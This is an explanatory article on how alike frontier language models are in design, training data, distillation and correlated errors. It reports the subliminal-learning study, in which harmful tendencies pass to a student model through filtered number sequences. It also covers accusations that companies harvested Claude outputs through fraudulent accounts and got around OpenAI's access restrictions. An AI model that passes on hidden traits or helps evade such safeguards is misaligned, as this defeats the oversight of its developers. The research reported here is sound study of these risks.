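# Measured convergence and correlated errors among frontier language models

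## What it means for language models to be alike

Homogeneity among language models is the degree to which models from different organisations resemble one another. They may be alike in their design, their training text, the numbers they compute internally, the questions they get wrong or the prose they produce. This matters in practice because using one model to check another's work, or taking a vote among five, helps little if they all fail on the same questions.

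### How developers make a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary comes next. It writes both chatbot answers and computer code by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The pick usually involves chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

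The probabilities come from a neural network, which consists of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Text enters as numbers, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The numbers a model computes internally for an input are its representation of that input. The network's architecture is its plan, which sets the number of layers, their width, and how they connect. Most leading models use the same broad architecture, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. Transformers have an "attention" mechanism, which computes how much each part of the text should count in processing the rest.

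A transformer with random weights produces gibberish. To find better weights, a developer (the organisation that trains and releases a model) first collects text from across the internet, filters it and removes duplicates. During pretraining, the transformer processes this text, and whenever it gives a low probability to the token that comes next, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not been trained to answer questions helpfully.

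Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check of whether mathematics or code is correct. Some developers also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can make two companies' models more alike even if the companies never exchange weights.

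Then the developer releases the model. If the weights are open, anyone can download the network and run it. If they are closed, users send text to the company's servers through an app or a programming interface (API) and get text back. An app often adds web search and filters, and sometimes runs several models behind one chat window, so two products can resemble each other or differ for reasons unrelated to the networks inside.

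### Homogeneity as a question about AI

People debating AI takeoff, the transition to very powerful AI, argued mostly about how fast it would go and whether it would be continuous or come in a jump. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed homogeneity as a separate dimension, which he defined as how similar the AI systems in use during the transition are likely to be. A slow, continuous takeoff with many competing organisations could still be homogeneous if they all ended up running much the same system.

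Hubinger expected AI systems to be alike, largely because of cost. Training a leading system takes far more computing power than running it, so its owner will run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival. Those that do train their own have a reason to stick to a method that has already worked, because a failed attempt would be very expensive. He predicted that the systems in use at any one time would probably all be aligned with human intentions, or all misaligned, to about the same degree.

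In reply, commenters questioned the concept of homogeneity itself. One objected that it is not a single quantity, since systems might well have similar learning algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and said that anyone who calls AI systems homogeneous should specify in what respect. Another thought the likely outcome was similar learning algorithms but different trained models, and suspected that fine-tuning can turn one model into more or less a different one. Hubinger agreed that fine-tuning matters up to a point, but argued that once a system is general enough, further tuning mostly determines which task it does.

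Nobody in that exchange had measurements to settle it. Still, the demand to say in what respect systems are alike is sound, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure homogeneity without doing so.

A later essay, by a researcher whom Hubinger mentored, brought in results from machine-learning theory to argue that models become more alike as they grow. It starts from a standard decomposition:

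expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias here is the gap between the truth and the average prediction of many models trained with the same recipe on different samples of data. Variance is how far the individual models scatter around that average. Several studies had found that variance first rises with model size, then peaks and falls. Past the peak, larger models from one recipe therefore make more similar predictions, and more of their remaining error is bias, which they have in common. The essay adds that neural networks seem more likely to compute simple functions even before training, which would push separate runs towards similar solutions.

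Its author was tentative about the conclusion, since the findings might not carry over to other architectures and tasks, and nobody knows how much leftover variance would make models behave differently. The theory also compares repeated runs of one recipe, whereas models from two companies differ in their data, post-training and many details of architecture. It therefore supports expecting agreement among a developer's own reruns much more strongly than agreement between competitors' models.

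### Five levels of likeness

Researchers have measured likeness between models at five levels, and what an outsider needs to check the measurements varies a good deal by level.

| Level | What researchers compare | Can an outsider check it in a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Architecture, size, training method | Only as far as the developer discloses it |
| Data | Training material, including outputs of other models | Only as far as the developer discloses it |
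| Representations | Internal numbers for the same inputs | No, this takes access to the network's internals |
| Errors | Which questions models get wrong, and with which wrong answers | Yes, by asking the questions |
| Writing | Wording, ideas and style in open-ended answers | Yes, by collecting answers |

Models that are alike in one respect can differ in another. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, reanalysed a randomised trial of a reading programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in the United States. Human graders had scored the pupils' essays, and the programme's estimated effect on their writing was 0.44. Yang and Wang gave the same essays and scoring rubric to eight language models and recalculated the effect from each model's scores. Two of the models, Olmo-3-7B and Gemma-3-27B, are transformers with open weights. Olmo's scores produced an effect of 0.19 and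 Gemma's an effect of 0.35, which is 84 percent larger, so a researcher's choice between them would have noticeably changed the published finding.

Gemma and Olmo did agree that the programme helped, as did the other six models. Gemma is about four times Olmo's size, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap between them comes from having different developers. It does show that knowing two models are both transformers is little help in predicting how they will mark an essay.

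### Equal scores and equal errors

Most public comparisons of models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions scored by the percentage answered correctly. Two models can get the same score without being alike. For example, if models A and B each answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, all three rows below are possible.

| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
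| No shared errors | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Errors fall independently | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| All errors shared | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If two models share no errors, at least one of them is right on every question, and a user who could tell which one would always have the correct answer. If they share all their errors, the second model adds no correct answers. Their scores aren't enough to distinguish these cases, but they do limit how many errors the models can share. On a 100-question test, two models that each get 40 questions right must share at least 20 errors, because they make 120 errors between them. Two models that each get 90 right can share anywhere from 0 to 10.

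Getting the same question wrong is also a weaker form of likeness than giving the same wrong answer. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must have given the same answer, but on a question with ten options they may have picked different wrong ones. A person comparing those answers would then notice that at least one is wrong.

Real models fall between the extremes. Yang and Wang compared models' answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions from 14 disciplines) and GPQA (448 expert-level science questions). Models of comparable accuracy gave different answers on 16 to 66 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among those with accuracy above 60 percent, the range was 16 to 38 percent. Yang and Wang fixed the prompts and ran the models without random sampling, so sampling cannot explain the differences. They conclude that models with similar scores can still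 diverge deeply.

A disagreement rate that looks high to someone expecting identical models can still go with more shared errors than chance would produce. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly and give different answers on 38. They disagree on every question that only one of them gets right, so there are at most 38 such questions, 19 for each model. Each model makes 30 errors, so at least 11 of them must be on the same questions, compared with 9 if the errors were independent. If the models disagree on only 16 questions, they share at least 22 errors. Judging the overlap requires a chance baseline, which is the overlap expected from unrelated models, and choosing that baseline takes some care.

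Models with equal scores can also differ in reliability. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) looked at how often models succeed when the same question is formulated in different ways.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, four models scored within 2.8 points of one another, but the share of questions they could answer reliably differed by up to 11.1 points. This is possible because a model that correctly answers every wording of half the questions can have the same average score as one that correctly answers half the wordings of every question.

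### What outsiders can inspect

Anyone with an account can query a closed model, so outsiders can study its errors and writing. They cannot access its representations, so research on representations relies mainly on models with open weights. Outsiders depend on what companies choose or are required to publish for information about design and data.

AI companies publish little about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since the team had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for information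 about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Such overlap alone may explain why two models do equally well on a benchmark, since both may have seen the questions in training.

Laws have begun to require some disclosure about training data. California has required a "high-level summary" since January 2026, and the European Union, which requires a summary on an official template, began enforcing its rule in August. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, which is the template's highest band and has no upper limit. The only dataset it names is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and it lists types of website rather than addresses. For synthetic data, which is training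 material generated by AI models, it names several OpenAI models and also mentions "specialized internal and third-party models" without identifying them. The identity of those third-party models would be among the most useful facts in the document for studying homogeneity. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) follows the same template and describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of an earlier one.

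The AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades these summaries, had found 80 of them and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that longer lists would not fix the problem, because they leave out how and why developers chose the material, such as which pages their web crawlers fetch first. This omission also matters when judging how alike two models are, because their developers can both name Common Crawl but filter it so differently that they train on very different text.

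Open weights do not solve this either, because they let researchers examine a model's architecture and representations but do not include a list of its training data. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release open weights and scored only 32 and 26 on Stanford CRFM's index, and AIAL gives the summary for DeepSeek-V4 a D+ on both counts. Fuller disclosure is possible, since Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, gets an A and an A+. For most leading models, though, a researcher who finds two making the same mistake cannot look up whether they learned it from the same text.

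## How similar model designs were from 2020 to 2026

Between 2020 and 2026, developers who publish their designs settled on the same choices for most parts of the transformer, then diverged on one of them, attention. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, is a convenient starting point. It has 175 billion parameters, or weights.

### The transformer of 2020

GPT-3 is a "decoder", meaning the computation at each position in a text can use only that position and earlier ones. The network first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. To record word order, it adds a second vector specific to the token's position. The result passes through a stack of layers, each containing attention followed by a feed-forward network.

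Attention multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to produce a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It then compares the query of the token at position *t* with the keys of all tokens up to *t*, and mixes their values accordingly:

output at *t* = Σ *a*(*t*,*i*) *v*(*i*), where *a*(*t*,*i*) is proportional to exp(*q*(*t*)·*k*(*i*) / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a key. The weights *a* add up to 1, and the tokens whose keys best match the query contribute most. Each layer runs many copies of this calculation in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head.

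The feed-forward network handles each token separately. It expands the vector to about four times its length, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and shrinks the vector back. Before both attention and the feed-forward network, LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps training stable. After each of the two, a residual connection adds the output to the vector as it was before LayerNorm. After the last layer, the model turns each vector into probabilities for the next token, which pretraining improves.

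GPT-3's layers alternated between full attention and a sparse pattern that covers mostly nearby tokens, according to *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of designs.

### The parts developers replaced in the same way

The first large models after GPT-3 differed in small ways. DeepMind's Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), used a simpler normalisation and encoded the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Meta's OPT kept learned position vectors. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, used ALiBi, which lowers attention scores as the distance between tokens grows.

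Meta's LLaMA combined several changes in one open design. *LLaMA* (2023) credits GPT-3 for normalising each step's input, Google's PaLM for the gated feed-forward network, and GPT-Neo for rotary positions.

Its normalisation, RMSNorm, divides the vector by the square root of its average squared entry without first subtracting the mean. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes RMSNorm as about as good as LayerNorm while needing less computation.

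Rotary position encoding (RoPE) pairs up the numbers in each query and key, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The query at position *m* rotates by *m*θ and the key at position *n* by *n*θ, so position affects their match only through the distance between them, *m* − *n*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as a main reason RoPE replaced learned position vectors, which don't cover positions beyond the length seen in training.

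The gated feed-forward network, SwiGLU, computes two expanded vectors instead of one and multiplies them entry by entry, so that one can suppress or amplify parts of the other. This takes three matrices instead of the older design's two. LLaMA therefore expanded vectors to 8/3 times their original length instead of 4 times, which keeps the number of weights the same (3 × 8/3 = 2 × 4 = 8 times the square of the original length).

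Another change, grouped-query attention, saves memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each of the 61 layers has 48 query heads that share 8 sets. At two bytes per number, the model stores about 250,000 bytes per token, compared with 1.5 million without sharing. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 25 gigabytes instead of 150.

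The table compares five open models. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) lists the choices for OPT, BLOOM and Llama 3.

| Model | Attention | Positions | Normalisation | Feed-forward network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta, 2022) | Full, separate keys for each head | Learned vectors | LayerNorm | Ungated |
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | Full, separate keys for each head | ALiBi | LayerNorm | Ungated |
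| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | Full, grouped-query | RoPE | RMSNorm | SwiGLU |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, 2024) | Full, compressed keys and values | RoPE | RMSNorm | SwiGLU, mixture of experts |
| K2-Horizon-375B (Abu Dhabi, 2026) | Full, grouped-query | RoPE | RMSNorm | SwiGLU, mixture of experts |

Meta replaced every entry in its row within two years, and DeepSeek came to use the same position encoding, normalisation and gating. Some of this is copying. The K2-Horizon team took the number of layers, their width and the arrangement of attention heads for three of its smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Researchers now treat the combination of RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU as standard. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses "Llama-style" to describe test models that have all three. Hubinger expected developers to stick to a method that had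 already worked, and that looks right for these parts.

Designs have since diverged a little. Google's Gemma 4 uses only a quarter of the rotary frequencies in some of its layers, according to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026), and the largest K2-Horizon model rotates half of each head. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a different feed-forward activation function, PolyNorm. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced even the residual connection with a more elaborate scheme for carrying information between layers, and Motif 3 uses a modified version of that scheme. These changes are small compared with those to attention.

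### Mixture-of-experts layers

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small trained router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and adds up their weighted outputs, so the model can have many parameters but use only a small share of them at a time. K2-Horizon-375B has 192 experts in each such layer and picks eight per token, plus one that processes every token. As a result, it uses about 24 billion of its parameters per token.

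Google's GShard used a mixture-of-experts design in 2020, with more than 600 billion parameters and two active experts per token. Since then, nearly everyone building a large open model has adopted the design. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) places DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 on one main line of design. The three models differ in whether they have a shared expert, how they spread work evenly among experts and how they distribute experts across chips.

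The same pattern holds among more recent models. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven high-performing open models as of 22 September 2026. Ten of them use only about 3 to 6 percent of their parameters to write each token, though they range in size from 176 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. The eleventh, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, uses all of its parameters. So the largest models have become more alike in this respect, while developers still often make small ones dense, meaning without experts.

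Computing costs explain much of the similarity in designs. K2-Horizon includes a mixture-of-experts model that has a seventh of the active parameters of a dense model trained on the same data, yet nearly matches its performance. The mixture-of-experts model also has a new attention mechanism, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of using experts.

### Where designs moved apart

Full attention compares every token with all earlier ones, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. Each head makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 500 billion for a text of a million tokens. Models that work for hours on software or research tasks read very long texts, and developers have found several ways to reduce this computation.

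Compressed attention stores a short vector for each token and derives the keys and values from it. DeepSeek introduced the best-known version, multi-head latent attention, in 2024. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, either a fixed window of recent tokens or tokens that the model selects.

Linear attention is a bigger departure, because it keeps no list of earlier tokens at all. In its simplest form it maintains a matrix *S* and updates it at every token:

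*S*(*t*) = *S*(*t*−1) + *k*(*t*) *v*(*t*)ᵀ, output at *t* = *S*(*t*)ᵀ *q*(*t*)

The output equals the sum of all earlier values, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. This is the formula for ordinary attention without the exponential and its rescaling. The matrix stays the same size however long the text gets, but the model can no longer look up a single earlier token exactly. Newer versions, such as Gated DeltaNet, can also fade or overwrite what the matrix holds. State-space models such as Mamba come from a different branch of mathematics, but the update in Mamba-2 has nearly the same form, with a factor in front of *S*(*t*−1) that makes older material fade.

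Because each method loses something, many developers now mix them across layers. The table shows examples from Tan and colleagues' inventory.

| Approach | Released models that use it |
|---|---|
| Full grouped-query attention throughout | K2-Horizon-375B, Mistral Medium 3.5 |
| Compressed attention throughout | DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 |
| Sparse selection throughout | GLM-5.3, LongCat-2.0 |
| Recent-token windows plus some full layers | Gemma 4, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Step-3.7-Flash |
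| Linear attention plus full, compressed or sparse layers | Qwen3.8, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| State-space layers plus full attention | Nemotron 3 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that attention designs are becoming more varied. They recorded 59 releases from 14 model families since 2022 and called a model hybrid if it combined different ways of handling earlier tokens. None of the 6 releases from 2022 and 2023 was hybrid, compared with 9 of 25 from 2024 and 2025 and 17 of 27 from 2026 up to September. They could not classify the remaining release because too little about it was disclosed.

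Researchers at Alibaba hand-picked this sample, and the company's own Qwen models account for 6 of the 17 recent hybrids. But the trend remains if each family is counted only once per period, with the families that have at least one hybrid going from none of 4 to 5 of 12 and then 9 of 12. The starting date is a more serious problem. GPT-3's alternating layers would probably make it a hybrid by this definition, so the inventory begins when attention was unusually uniform, and part of the later spread is a return to variety.

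These varied designs also have some features in common. Nine of the 17 hybrids from 2026 use linear attention in about three layers of every four. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) offers a possible reason besides imitation. When the developers of a model called Kimi Linear compared ratios using equal amounts of computation, three to one performed best. An even split performed almost as well, so the evidence for that exact ratio is not overwhelming. GLM-5.3-Flash combines the linear attention introduced with Kimi Linear and a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek used earlier, although its overall design differs from those of both companies' models.

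The practical differences are still large. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model's main store of keys and values takes 890 bytes per token. K2-Horizon-375B, released the same month, needs about 280 times as much if each number takes two bytes. DeepSeek's model also splits its layers into two halves and lets most of a user's text skip most of the second half, so it activates 8 billion parameters per token while reading and 16 billion while writing.

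All these models still generate text one token at a time. Diffusion language models instead start from masked or scrambled text and fill in many positions together over several rounds. They remain marginal among open models. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* counts them among the alternatives and finds that the largest and most capable open models, from DeepSeek R1 to MiniMax-M2, were still transformers generating text token by token. The K2-Horizon team uses diffusion as an add-on that speeds up some of its models by up to 2.2 times without changing their output. Tan and colleagues' inventory cannot show whether diffusion is spreading, because it covers only models that generate text token by token.

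Raschka also compares recent models with GPT-2 in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026. He finds them structurally similar and asks whether developers are merely polishing the same foundations. This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' finding, since he considers the whole transformer and they consider one part of it. All eleven leading models in their study keep some layers that can look up individual earlier tokens, as attention did in 2020.

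### Training methods as part of the design

Identical networks become different assistants if developers train them differently, so this comparison includes training methods. GPT-3 had only pretraining. In 2022 OpenAI added preference training with InstructGPT. People ranked answers, a second model learned to predict their rankings, and OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. According to *Transformer models*, the GPT-3.5 models were basically versions of InstructGPT. Other developers soon trained assistants in similar ways.

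The next addition came in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers improves models. DeepSeek published its own method with R1 in January 2025. By September 2026 the approach was routine enough for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* to state that its post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation". DeepSeek changed the supply of tasks and data instead. It fine-tuned the model on example answers, applied reinforcement learning and finished with on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them.

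The K2-Horizon team used much the same methods in a different order. It trained five copies of its largest model with reinforcement learning, one each for search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. An automatic checker scored the results each time. The team then merged the copies by combining their weights and fine-tuned the merged model on examples to fill the remaining gaps. For its smallest model, it instead alternated between mathematics and coding, because the mathematics recipe on its own made the model's outputs lose variety. According to *K2-Horizon*, post-training is the part of the recipe that differs most between model sizes.

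Developers have added the same kinds of training in roughly the same years, though their choice of methods is more alike than how they use them. Pretraining itself has barely changed. DeepSeek-V3 also learned to predict tokens beyond the next one, an idea later used in Motif 3, but DeepSeek left that component out of the main pretraining of V4.1-Flash.

### What developers of closed models disclose

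Nearly all the evidence from 2026 comes from open models, because the developers of closed models have largely stopped describing their designs. In 2021 DeepMind published a table of Gopher's layers, heads and widths. In the latest edition of Stanford CRFM's transparency index, from December 2025, DeepMind's parent company Google is one of six companies that scored no points for model information. The most basic item in that category covers the model's size, components, architecture, and types of input and output. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that the models assessed for those six companies included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic is not among the six, but a company can score points in the category without describing its architecture, because the category has several items.

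This matters because closed models lead the field. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the top four models on a general capability index on 1 September were closed and the next four were open. The developers whose designs researchers can compare have also changed. The early published designs include those of leading models from American and British laboratories, whereas ten of the eleven recent models in Tan and colleagues' study come from Chinese companies. A difference between 2020 and 2026 may therefore partly reflect which developers still publish their designs.

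It is a reasonable guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use mixture-of-experts layers and some more efficient form of attention, since they face the same costs and can read the open reports. But the public record doesn't show whether they settled on nearly identical designs or three quite different ones.

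## Shared training data, distillation and post-training

Developers who never work together can still teach their models the same things by training on the same documents or on the outputs of one another's models, or by using similar post-training.

### Common sources of text

Several early developers published the mixture of text they trained their models on. The table gives each source's percentage share, as reported in the GPT-3, Gopher and LLaMA papers.

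| Source | GPT-3 (2020) | Gopher (2021) | LLaMA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82 | 58 | 82 |
| Books | 16 | 27 | 4.5 |
| News | not listed | 10 | not listed |
| Wikipedia | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Code from GitHub | not listed | 3 | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers and Stack Exchange | not listed | not listed | 4.5 |

Web pages were the largest source of training data for GPT-3, Gopher and LLaMA, though not necessarily the same pages. Common Crawl supplied all of LLaMA's web pages and nearly three-quarters of GPT-3's, while DeepMind collected most of Gopher's itself. Wikipedia may matter more than its small share of the data suggests, because developers use the same Wikipedia and repeat it during training. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on its Wikipedia text about 3.4 times and Meta trained LLaMA on its own copy about 2.5 times, whereas OpenAI used less than half of the Common Crawl text it had for GPT-3.

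Developers of today's leading closed models publish no such breakdown, but open models allow some measurement. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, searched the post-training data of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), for passages that also appear in 15 common test sets. Nine of the test sets overlapped with the training data by 2 percent or less, and six by 7 to 30 percent, which they trace to shared upstream data. Another developer that used the same upstream data would have trained its model on largely the same passages.

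Developers also buy data from the same firms. Scale AI, which pays people to write and rate example answers, sold to both Google and OpenAI before Meta bought 49 percent of it in June 2025. Reuters then reported that Google planned to stop using Scale. AI companies don't publish what they buy, so it is unclear how often the same contractors, or the same instructions to contractors, shaped competing models.

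*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) uses the term "component-sharing hypothesis" for the idea that decision-makers who share components such as training data or models will produce more similar outcomes. The concern is that one person could fail everywhere, such as a job applicant whom every employer's system rejects. In tests on algorithmic fairness benchmarks, sharing training data reliably made this worse, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, gave mixed results because the method of adaptation strongly influenced how similar the outcomes were. The tests did not compare assistants from competing companies, but they are a reason not to assume that models with a common starting point will always behave alike.

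### Training on competitors' models

Some distillation between organisations is public. Ai2 trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on about 2.3 million worked solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It trained the ordinary assistant version partly on outputs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Studies that compare Olmo 3 with Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT models are therefore not comparing independently trained models.

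Other cases are in dispute. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest outputs.

The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which yields training data for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a rubric so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign,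 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Later accusations involved larger numbers. In June, Anthropic told US senators about a campaign by Alibaba's Qwen lab (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September figures were higher still (The Jerusalem Post, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*).

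| Accused company | Anthropic's count of exchanges with Claude | Published |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million (April to June) | June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million (May to July) | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are more than five times the number of worked solutions that Ai2 used for Olmo 3, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are about a fifteenth of that number. The comparison is rough because an exchange may be one step in a longer task and a developer might discard most of what it collects.

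NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory, adds StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. It describes distillation as the core of all six companies' AI development, and states that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3 and GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2. It also states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least that detail cannot be right as written, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, months after R1.

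China's foreign ministry called the advisory unfounded accusations and smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). A commerce ministry spokesperson told the state-run *Global Times* that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment on the June accusation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Researchers outside the companies doubted the case against Moonshot in particular, citing a lack of evidence, and some stressed Kimi K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

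DeepSeek responded to the earlier suspicion about OpenAI's models in material accompanying its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It wrote that the base model's pretraining text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it had not deliberately used OpenAI outputs. It added that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. The same would apply to any developer that crawls the recent web, which makes it hard to distinguish shared data from distillation.

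Anthropic attributes the campaigns based on internet addresses, payment patterns and account details, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence can show that a company collected outputs, but not how much of the material went into a particular model or how much more that model came to resemble Claude. Anthropic also has commercial and political interests here, since it cites the campaigns in support of US export controls on chips. Still, given several accusers and millions of exchanges, distillation seems likely to have made some Chinese and American models more alike, by an unknown amount.

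Distillation of frontier models may be declining. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. The US agencies also advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, which could make the resulting models worse copies. Neither measure affects models that have already been distilled.

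### Hidden lineage

Two models' answers can be similar enough to raise the suspicion of a common origin, even when no one has made an accusation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22 percent of the questions wrong, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time, differing on only about 4 of some 3,100 questions. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would have differed on about 2,000.

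For comparison, two Llama models from Meta, one of which adds image input to a related text model, agreed on 97 percent of the questions they both missed. The Google and Writer models agreed even more often, yet Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between them. The answers alone can't show whether one is a version of the other, both descend from the same model, or the leaderboard's operators accidentally recorded one model's answers under both names.

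A pair like this distorts research on homogeneity because a researcher who sorts models by company would count it as evidence that competitors' models err alike. The pair is coded this way in Kim and colleagues' own regression of agreement on company and accuracy. One pair among 2,485 hardly changes an average, but nobody knows how many other models have weaker, undisclosed links.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

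Whether two models share a base model also affects what distillation can transfer, as Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the sequences. Asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student this way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

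The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, including different sizes of GPT-4.1. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights. This suggests that the numbers don't encode the preference for owls in a form that every model can learn.

A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start from weights θ, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. On any input, their outputs then differ by about *J*δ, where the matrix *J* records how much each output responds to each weight. One small training step that pulls the student's outputs towards the teacher's (with squared error and step size η) changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. To see whether this points in the same direction as δ, take the product of the two:

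δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*δ = η|*J*δ|² ≥ 0

The product is never negative, so the step never moves the student against the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the inputs are about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student and teacher start from different weights, because a given connection then has a different function in each network.

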